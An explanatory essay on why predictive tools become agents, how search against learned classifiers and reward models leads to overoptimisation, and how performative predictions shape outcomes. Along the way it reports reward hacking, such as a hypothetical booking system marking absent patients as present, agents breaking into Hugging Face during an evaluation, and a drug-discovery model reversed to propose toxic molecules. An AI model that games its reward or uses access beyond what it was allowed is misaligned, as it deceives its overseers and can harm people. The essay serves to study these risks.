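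### Where the goal sits

These systems all behave as if they had goals, but an engineer who wanted to redirect them would have to change different things.

The training labels determine which outcome a behavioural clone's actions favour. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict the move Stockfish chose directly, with 1,968 possible moves as the labels. To make such a network play to lose, an engineer would have to relabel the positions with losing moves and retrain it.

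For the network that predicts the value of moves, code outside the network determines whether the program plays the moves rated highest or lowest. If an engineer changed "highest" to "lowest" in the line that picks the move, the program would play whatever the network rated worst, with the network's parameters unchanged. Someone who studied only the network could not tell which version of the code was in use.

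A language model in a loop takes much of its direction from the prompt. The same network and scaffold could book scans or cancel them, depending on a sentence in the prompt that anyone with access can edit. The training text determines what the network treats as a likely way to carry out the request.

Finally, training can give the network a goal that is stored in its parameters and so persists when the prompt and the code change. An inner optimiser would be an example. Reinforcement learning is a more direct route, because it adjusts the parameters according to the results of the network's actions.

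A safety check has to cover whichever of these places supplies the direction. This is easiest when the direction comes from a few lines of code that people can audit, and hardest when it is spread over billions of parameters.

### From reporting an action to carrying it out

Karnofsky's tool AI, which calculates and displays options, already contains most of this machinery. In his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, he sketched it as a program that works roughly like this:

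```
build a scoring rule from the user's request
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome of the action
    score the outcome
    if this is the best score so far, remember the action
report the remembered action
```

The chess program follows almost the same steps as Karnofsky's program, but it plays the remembered move, which Karnofsky's would only report. Tallinn asked whether adding his "master" program, a loop around the predictor, would be a trivial way to turn the tool into a general agent. Karnofsky answered that it probably would be. He thought a program that could only send data over a network might achieve less than a healthy person with plenty of money.

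Tallinn also suggested that the obvious way to make the tool more powerful would be to ask it how to improve its own code. Karnofsky was less sure. He thought the tool might be able to design weapons and cures before it could improve its own predictions, and he expected its owner to ask for those first.

The wrapper is easier to build for chess than in general, because a program can check 30 legal moves one by one. Yudkowsky had objected that no program could check all the actions available in the world this way. A language model avoids this problem by proposing a few actions that a person might take in the same situation. The wrapper then has to check only those, though it may miss better ones.

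### Why tools might turn into agents

If the wrapper is this short, people will add it whenever it benefits them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect that they will.

One reason to turn a classifier into an agent is that agents act faster. Under Amdahl's law, time spent waiting for a person limits how much a better program can speed up the whole process. If a human check takes up half the time needed for each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the overall speed. Letting the program trade without the check removes that limit. Gwern adds that customers usually want a result rather than a prediction. For example, people who ask for a route want to get to their destination, preferably without driving.

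A person working with the network may also stop improving its decisions. People who played chess with the help of programs at first chose most of the moves themselves. As the programs improved, these players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the removal of people from decisions. A hospital, for example, has reasons to keep a radiologist involved that don't apply to a trading firm.

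Gwern also argues that a system predicts better when it chooses what to compute and what to learn. Suppose growths above some unknown size are malignant, and a laboratory wants to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests growths of random sizes, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs 10, because each test halves the range and ten halvings divide it by 1,024. He finds similar gains when networks choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to work on a problem, or which examples to train on. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

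Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, and then it is a tool. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

Gwern's argument about speed is stronger than the argument about intelligence, and it assumes only that users compete. The argument about intelligence relies on a very broad sense of "action". A network that concentrates on one corner of a scan directs only its own computation, and it needs no preference about the patient to do so. The argument is stronger when the most useful data can come only from intervening in the world. Even then, a person could approve each experiment, though this would cause the delay described in the argument about speed.

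Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the advice a tool would give. Suppose someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing its owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

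One reader replied that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create an agent that carried on afterwards, because that would disobey the instruction. Armstrong answered that a tool can follow the instruction by suggesting a plan and stopping, even if the plan involves creating an agent.

Armstrong's argument applies only to a tool that can represent itself as a resource and output a plan for using itself. None of the scan classifier's three labels or the 1,968 chess moves is such a plan. A language model can produce one, since people often write about automating things. But the danger would come from carrying out the plan, and the tool could recommend it without wanting anyone to follow it. The word "want" in both titles is therefore misleading, because the pressure comes mainly from the users and their goals.

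### Services that stay separate

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues against the idea that capable AI must end up as an agent. He describes a future in which many separate services translate, design, predict and drive, while others develop new services. Together, these services could be as capable as any single agent without having one overall goal.

Drexler argues that economists' conditions for rational choice are weaker than they sound. A system violates them only if its choices conflict with one another, so a system that acts only once always meets them. Even if every service maximised something, the collection as a whole would not have to. One service might propose a plan and another criticise it, and a client could deal with either separately. He also points out that a fixed function, such as a translator that maps one string of text to another,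 cannot negotiate with other services or adapt to their purposes.

This also answers part of Gwern's argument about intelligence. If choosing what to learn makes a system better, a development service can make that choice and then deliver a fixed product. Drexler notes that learning and acting are already separate in standard reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm doesn't act and the trained agent doesn't learn from its actions.

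Drexler's case shows that capable services need not merge, though people could still combine them. He concedes that services could together produce complex agent behaviour, up to that of a single general agent, and that its unintended emergence "must be a real concern". The example of the fixed function is also less reassuring for language models. Each call to a language model is a fixed function of its input text, but two copies that exchange messages can negotiate, because the text serves as their memory. The separation Drexler relies on therefore depends on what the scaffold lets the services share.

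### The forecasts in 2026

In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI able to do most of what people can. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisited this claim 11 years later. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, but thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as possible.

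As of 2026, that judgement looks right. The leading developers sell their systems as agents that can run commands and work through long tasks, and they train them further with reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. Karnofsky was still right that the first of these systems would start out as predictors. A scaffold can also still separate calculation from action by waiting for a person's approval before it runs a command, but waiting removes much of the value of a system that people buy to work unattended.

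Reinforcement learning trains these agents on more than examples of what people do, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about predictors from their behavior. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI traced the activity to a research model from reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June.

Suppose a hospital trains a booking system only to predict what its clerks did. Training weakens any behaviour that makes the system less likely to predict the clerks' recorded choices, regardless of how that behaviour would affect the hospital. If the hospital then rewards the system for the number of appointments recorded as completed, training strengthens whatever raises that number. This could include sending better reminders, but also marking absent patients as present, even if no clerk had ever done so. Unlike the first kind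 of training, the second selects actions for their effects.

Another commenter on the 2023 post credited imitation with much of ChatGPT's common sense. A model that has learned from human text is likely to interpret "fill the cauldron" as a person would, without flooding the room to make sure it is full. Reward can strengthen or weaken that habit, depending on what it measures.

An incident involving an agent trained with reinforcement learning therefore does not show that a pure predictor in the same loop would have acted the same way. A predictor might still imitate an intruder if the text it was given made an intrusion the likely continuation. To tell whether reinforcement learning or imitation explains the incident, researchers would have to compare the agent with a version of its network trained only on text, using the same task and scaffold.

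## What happens when a search optimises against a classifier

Developers who want to reward a system for helpful answers or well-written stories can't count these directly, as a hospital can count completed appointments, so they often train a classifier to recognise them and use its score as the reward. A search then produces the classifier's inputs and keeps those with the highest scores, whereas the scan classifier scores scans from whichever patients turn up.

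The search program keeps the candidate that the classifier scores highest. Neither needs a motivation, and the classifier network does not need to run a search internally. The classifier would give the same scores if the program kept the lowest-scoring candidate instead, and the program only has to compare numbers. Together, though, they can find inputs unlike anything the classifier's developers have seen.

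### How the search works

The simplest method is best-of-n, which doesn't change any network's parameters. A language model writes n answers to a question, a classifier scores them, and a short program returns the highest-scoring answer.

Gradient ascent on the input uses the same calculus as training, but the program keeps the parameters fixed and changes the scan. It moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score of a chosen label.

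Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose the raw score for a tumour were a weighted sum of the scan's 250,000 brightness values, which run from 0 to 1, and the weights had an average size of 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.002 in the direction that raises the score, too little for a radiologist to notice, would add 250,000 × 0.01 × 0.002, or 5. The patient with a tumour probability of 0.035 would then have a probability of 0.84, if the other two raw scores stayed the same.

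The third method is reinforcement learning with a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability that A is better is 0.88. The calculation is a softmax over two labels, "A is better" and "B is better", so a reward model is a kind of classifier. A policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

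### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. True value and error have the same spread, so each contributes half of this on average, or about 2.3.

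The classifier's errors average zero over all the candidates, but the search introduces a bias by picking a candidate partly because its error is large and positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors: the true value's share of the winning score equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would score about 7.2 but have a true value of about 1.4.

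The search is still useful, since the winner is worth 2.3 on average, compared with 0 for a random candidate and 3.2 for the best candidate. If the errors are normally distributed, adding candidates always improves the expected result, even though the gap between the winner's score and its value keeps growing.

This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve. As a crude example, suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 gets an enormous score regardless of its true value, while the others behave as before. Any search that finds such a candidate will choose it, and its true value will be 0 on average.

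| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value if 1 in 1,000 gets an enormous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Increasing the search from 100 candidates to 10,000 removes its entire benefit. A check of 100 random candidates would probably have missed the problem, since there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them would get an enormous score.

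Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how the winner's true value changes as the number of candidates grows, assuming that true values have a maximum. With normal errors, the winner's value approaches that maximum. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are somewhat more common, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the value of a random candidate, and it can fall below that if the errors vary most among the worst candidates.

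Developers often try to limit a search by penalising a policy for moving far from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that this may not help if errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies can then get arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward might not.

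Evidence from real answers is also fairly reassuring. In public data with 32 answers per question, Gui and colleagues found that failures from extreme scores were rare and occurred only in code generation. They warn against assuming that a search will keep improving beyond the number of candidates tested. A classifier's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a search will work, because with 64 candidates the winner comes from roughly the top 1 per cent of scores about half the time, and errors confined to that 1 per cent hardly affect the average.

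### Images made from a classifier

Gradient ascent can easily change the label an ordinary classifier gives an image, because alterations too small for people to see can be enough. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to resist such alterations. During training, a program searched for the small alteration to each image that raised the loss most, and the network then learned from the altered image. This makes a network less likely to rely on patterns that people cannot see.

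The researchers then used this classifier to make pictures. They began with a random image whose pixel statistics matched those of the chosen category, and adjusted it repeatedly to raise the classifier's score for that category. This produced varied, realistic pictures from a set of 1,000 categories. The same technique filled in missing parts of photographs and turned rough sketches of animals into realistic images. Nobody had trained the classifier to draw, and it labelled only 45 per cent of real images correctly.

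The pictures scored better than those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one measure of quality and worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. The pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, inputs optimised to receive a particular label, and that these often fool other classifiers too. A second classifier is therefore a weak check on the first if both respond to the same patterns.

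A high score can also reflect something other than the object in the label. One classifier for horses and zebras relied on backgrounds instead of the animals. A search can then raise the zebra score by changing the scenery without changing the horse.

Classifiers have also been used to steer diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better pictures when the classifier is robust.

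### Over-optimised reward models

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues measured this effect in reward models. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy's answers against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

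At first the gold score rose along with the proxy's score. Then it fell while the proxy's score continued to rise. The researchers described these curves in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score is

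best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

where α reflects how quickly the score rises at first and β how quickly the gains disappear. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Approximate number of answers | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
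| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after seeing all the results.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimisation worse. A penalty on the KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

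Selecting for normally distributed errors only slows the gains in the gold score, so it cannot explain why the score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length. A search then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps, but the proxy keeps rewarding it. The search itself causes this distribution shift, so checking the proxy on the original data would not reveal it.

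The experiment used the gold model as a stand-in for people, so it did not measure any gap between that model's preferences and people's. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that more capable systems might not follow the same curves.

The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train a policy directly on preferences, when GPT-4 judged the answers.

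### Whether larger reward models still fail

Reward models can now be much larger than those of 2022, and some reason in words before giving a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to train policies that write stories. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes, and agreed with 79 per cent of the votes on stories it had not seen.

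When judges gave only a verdict, a policy with 4 billion parameters kept benefiting from judges larger than itself. But a judge's accuracy poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories, yet the verdict-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

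One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 from the gold judge, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge finished at 542. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives another example of misleading high scores. In a best-of-n test of three reward models, the standard model gave its chosen answers the highest scores, but a gold model rated those answers lowest.

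More training data also raises the gold score slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the best gold score each could reach when used to select from up to 8,192 candidates. This peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the pattern continued, another gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion. For the smallest proxies, growth with the logarithm itself fitted about as well, and under that pattern the same gain would require 150 million.

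Larger reward models therefore still fail in this way, though usually after the policy has improved further. These experiments relied on gold models, so they cannot show how people would have rated the answers.

### A toxicity predictor used in reverse

A search can be dangerous even when the score is accurate. In 2020, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which looks for drugs for rare diseases, was invited to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons about how drug-discovery AI might be misused. The company's software generated and scored molecules, and its researchers normally used toxicity data to avoid harmful ones. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they decided to search for toxic substances instead.

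In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, the software generated 40,000 molecular designs. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers did not make or test any of them, and they stopped narrowing down the results.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes the change as little more than reversing a sign, so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score instead of lowering it. A classifier built to help a search avoid something can also guide the search towards it. A more accurate reward model is usually safer to optimise against, but a more accurate toxicity predictor would make this search more dangerous.

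The model predicted that the 40,000 molecules would be toxic, but that doesn't prove they all are. The search selected them for their high scores, so the predictions probably overstate their toxicity on average, as in the normal example. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* also responded to the claim that the model generated "likely deadly molecules" with "Well, maybe." The demonstration is stronger evidence that people can easily redirect such software than that they could make a weapon with it.

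The researchers suggested checking users' credentials and giving access only through an interface that limits what people can request. These measures restrict who can attach a search to the predictor. Access is the right place to intervene because the predictor has no preference about how people use it.

### A learned category of happiness

Some researchers have proposed using a classifier's output as the goal of a much more capable system. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that the more intelligent machines were rewarded when people were happy.

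Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so smiley faces would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered him in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay now on the website Read the Sequences.

His main point is that examples do not determine how a category extends to new cases. Suppose the training data contains smiles, frowns, cats and boats. One category that fits the data includes human smiles but not molecular smiley faces, while another includes both. Nobody can tell from the data which is right, because that depends on what people want from the category.

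Many categories can fit the same data, even when the images are very small. There are 16 possible black-and-white images two pixels wide and two high, and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels 10 of the images, 64 of these divisions still fit the labels. At 256 pixels square, there are 2^65,536 possible images, and far more ways to divide them. A learner therefore has to favour some categories over others before it sees any data, and its way of choosing may differ from a person's.

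Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Researchers train a network to detect camouflaged tanks, and it works on all their test photographs but fails for the army. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

He thinks Hibbard underestimated how many human values go into deciding what counts as a smile. Hibbard used those values to see that a molecular smiley face was the wrong answer, then assumed that a machine would see this too.

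Even a perfect smile detector would not solve the problem, because a smile is only a sign of happiness. A weak machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but if it became powerful enough, it could force their faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard later proposed that people's expressions of agreement should help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing.

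### Whether a classifier could learn a moral sense

In *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, Alexander was more hopeful about learned categories. A child who is told that a sparrow and a raven are birds, and that a bat is not, can soon classify other animals without being able to define a bird. Alexander argued that children learn morality in a similar way, from adults who tell them that hitting is bad and sharing is good. An AI system might therefore learn a moral sense from examples and use it to judge new situations.

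He considered the objection that such a system might learn that happiness is good and forcibly inject everyone with heroin. He replied that people don't reach this conclusion, though he did not know why. The reason might be a quirk of how people classify things, or forced heroin might really have little in common with other good things. He suggested that researchers look for settings that make classifiers judge such cases more as people do.

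Yudkowsky replied in the comments that being impressed by human moral learning was "drawing the target around the arrow". An archer who does this cannot miss. People likewise judge human moral conclusions by human standards, so human learning seems to arrive at the right ones. His example was that people do not count a tiny arrangement of iron atoms as a paperclip, although by another standard it clearly is one. He also doubted that giving AI systems motivations as tangled as human ones would help them generalise well.

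The experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that a category can fit its examples and still fail on new cases. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's choices, yet the proxies gave high scores to answers that the gold model rated poorly. The results for reasoning judges also weaken Hibbard's reply, since judges that were better at recognising existing examples were not always better targets for optimisation. One of Alexander's readers added that image networks can confidently label random noise as real objects.

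In these results, moderate optimisation improved the gold score, and larger proxies allowed more of it, so a learned category does not necessarily fail as soon as a search begins. The robust image classifier is also an example of what Alexander hoped for, because a change in training made its high-scoring inputs look much more like what people mean by the label. That result was for objects in photographs, though, and the training protected only against small changes to an image.

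The comparison with people also overlooks how little they search. Someone deciding what to do usually considers a few options, most of them familiar, and other people can object to a bad choice. Another of Alexander's readers argued that human moral judgement works reasonably well partly because society and the brain limit what each person can do. People's moral sense may therefore seem robust because nobody has searched millions of unfamiliar actions for the one it rates most highly. Tice and colleagues improved their models' choices in new situations by adding documents about well-behaved AI to training, but the models chose between only two written options at a time.

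Developers could use a moral classifier to reject plans instead of using its score as a goal. This removes the reward for ever higher moral scores, but a search that optimises for another goal can still find the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 harmful plans, and a search for profitable plans generates 10,000 harmful ones. About 10 of these will pass, and if harm is profitable, the search may well choose one of them.

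## What happens when predictions change what they predict

Forecasts about people can change what they predict, because people read them and act on them, whereas a tumour stays the same whatever score a classifier gives the scan. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates this with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a false rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their savings, and since no bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, the rumour comes true two days later and the bank collapses.

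Merton, a sociologist, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that becomes true by changing how people behave. He also mentioned "suicidal" prophecies, which change behaviour in a way that stops them from coming true. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out, for example, that a forecast of an epidemic may prompt such drastic public health measures that it later looks mistaken. By contrast, astronomers' predictions do not affect the orbit of Halley's comet.

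In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2009) adds the condition that at least some of the people involved don't realise their own belief helped to cause the outcome. The depositors see the bank fail and conclude that they were right to worry. A training program that receives only forecasts and outcomes can likewise score a forecast as correct without accounting for the forecast's effect on the outcome.

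### A forecast that affects its own accuracy

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it leads to actions that influence the predicted outcome.

Suppose a service publishes the probability p that a bank will fail within a year, and does this for many similar banks. Depositors react to the forecast, so the true chance of failure depends on p. Call this chance f(p), and suppose that

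f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Suppose that when a forecaster publishes p as a bank's chance of failing, the actual chance becomes f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. A bank with a published forecast of 0 then has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with a forecast of 1 has a 90 per cent chance. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. The only fixed point here is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

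The service could reach this number without searching for it. Suppose it first forecasts 1, and 90 per cent of the banks fail. It refits its predictor to this result and publishes 0.9 the next year, so 82 per cent fail. Its later forecasts are 0.82, 0.756 and so on, each a fifth closer to 0.5 than the one before. After ten rounds, the forecast is 0.554.

If the service starts with a forecast of 0, it next publishes 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244, and its forecasts keep rising toward 0.5. Each update makes the forecast more accurate and bank failures more common. Depositors would have been better off if the service had kept its original forecast, which was too low by 10 percentage points, because only one bank in ten would have failed.

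Retraining does not always lead to stable predictions. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a traffic jam, so that a forecast of p leads to jams on a fraction f(p) = 1 − p of days. A forecast of 0.9 leads to jams on 10 per cent of days, so retraining lowers the forecast to 0.1. The drivers then return, and the next retraining raises it to 0.9 again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if a small change in the predictor causes only a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge. They also assume that the same predictor always provokes the same reaction, so their result does not cover depositors who gradually stop trusting the service.

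There may be several fixed points. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give a nonlinear version of the bank example with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With their formula, repeated retraining from a forecast of 0.55 lowers it to 0.1, while retraining from 0.65 raises it to 0.9. The forecasts end up accurate in both cases, but the starting point determines whether 10 or 90 per cent of the banks fail.

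### Why the self-consistent forecast scores worst

Forecasters often measure accuracy by squared error. If a failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, the error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. For the straight-line example, the expected error is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.10 + 0.60p − 0.60p²

The expected squared error is highest at 0.5, the only forecast that is exactly right. Splitting the error into two parts shows why. The first part, f(p) × (1 − f(p)), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the second, (p − f(p))², comes from publishing the wrong probability.

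| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Error from uncertainty | Error from wrong probability | Total expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

An extreme forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes it much easier to predict whether the banks will fail. The score does not depend on whether the forecast saves most of the banks or ruins them.

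Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a predictor can be the best available. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would do better on the data it produces. Once half the banks have failed, no single number fits the results better than 0.5, so 0.5 is stable. A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce. In the bank example, 0 and 1 are both optimal.

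The stable and optimal forecasts are closer when forecasts have less influence. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast chance of heads, the stable forecast is 0.75. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although the true chance of heads is then only 0.77. With squared error and a true chance that is a linear function of the forecast, the optimal forecast is always 0 or 1 once the slope is above 0.5.

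### Feedback in real data

For example, a shop might order 100 loaves because it expects to sell 100, and then sell them all. The sales record would match the forecast even if 200 customers had wanted bread, and a predictor trained on that record would keep forecasting sales of 100.

Predictive policing can create a similar loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 past crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day, software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one crime. After 100 days, police have recorded 111 crimes in the first district and still only 10 in the second. The software predicted every day that most recorded crime would be in the first district, and it was right each time.

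In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. In their simulation, it sent officers mainly to areas that already appeared often in police records, although estimates based on a health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. Danielle Ensign and colleagues later proved, for a simplified model, that such software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. These results come from a simulation and a simplified model, so they do not measure how much this has happened in any real city. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may also deter crime, which would tend to reduce recorded crime in the patrolled areas.

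Medical records can contain this kind of feedback before anyone deploys a predictor. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a case in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than other patients because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to treat them less aggressively would remove the reason for their low risk.

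People can also change what a classifier receives as input. Many investors use software to judge whether a company's reports sound positive or negative, and in 2011 researchers published a list of negative words for financial texts. The US National Bureau of Economic Research reported in 2020 that, after the list came out, companies expecting many machine readers used fewer of the listed words relative to similar unlisted words. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of machine readers went with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the share of listed negative words. Still, it shows companies adapting their reports to the software that reads them.

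Biggs stresses how hard it is to show that a belief caused the outcome that seemed to confirm it. Observing that a forecast came true isn't enough, because self-fulfilling forecasts also come true, as the rumour about Merton's bank did. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains why more outcome data may not help. It describes a stable predictor as one that can't be proved suboptimal using the data it induces, and shows that a predictor can shape events while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. An auditor would therefore need evidence about what would have happened under another forecast, for example from sending some patrols to districts chosen at random.

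### Steering by selection

Refitting the bank predictor to observed failures moves it towards 0.5. Choosing between predictors by their results moves it in the opposite direction.

Suppose the service tries two versions in different regions, one forecasting 0.6 and the other 0.7. Their expected errors are 0.244 and 0.226, so the company keeps the second. If it then repeatedly tests slightly altered copies and keeps the best, the forecasts climb until they reach 1 and 90 per cent of the banks fail. Refitting the second version to its own results would instead have lowered its forecast from 0.7 to 0.66.

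None of these versions needs any information about depositors, and each could be a program that always prints the same number. The company doesn't need to want bank failures either, since it only compares error rates. The selection is noisy, so the company would need several hundred forecasts from each version to reliably detect the difference between 0.6 and 0.7. A large online service could collect that many in minutes.

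Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection could have this effect on learning programs. They call an incentive for a behaviour hidden if the behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system would not learn it, however long it trained. Changing the training procedure can reveal the incentive even if the loss stays the same.

The change studied was population-based training, which trains many networks side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the size of the training steps.

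In the first test, a program had to predict two random numbers that were each zero on average, so the best prediction for a single round was zero for both. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round and so perfectly predictable. Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Programs trained with population-based training and a large population often did, making less accurate predictions in one round that made the next one easier.

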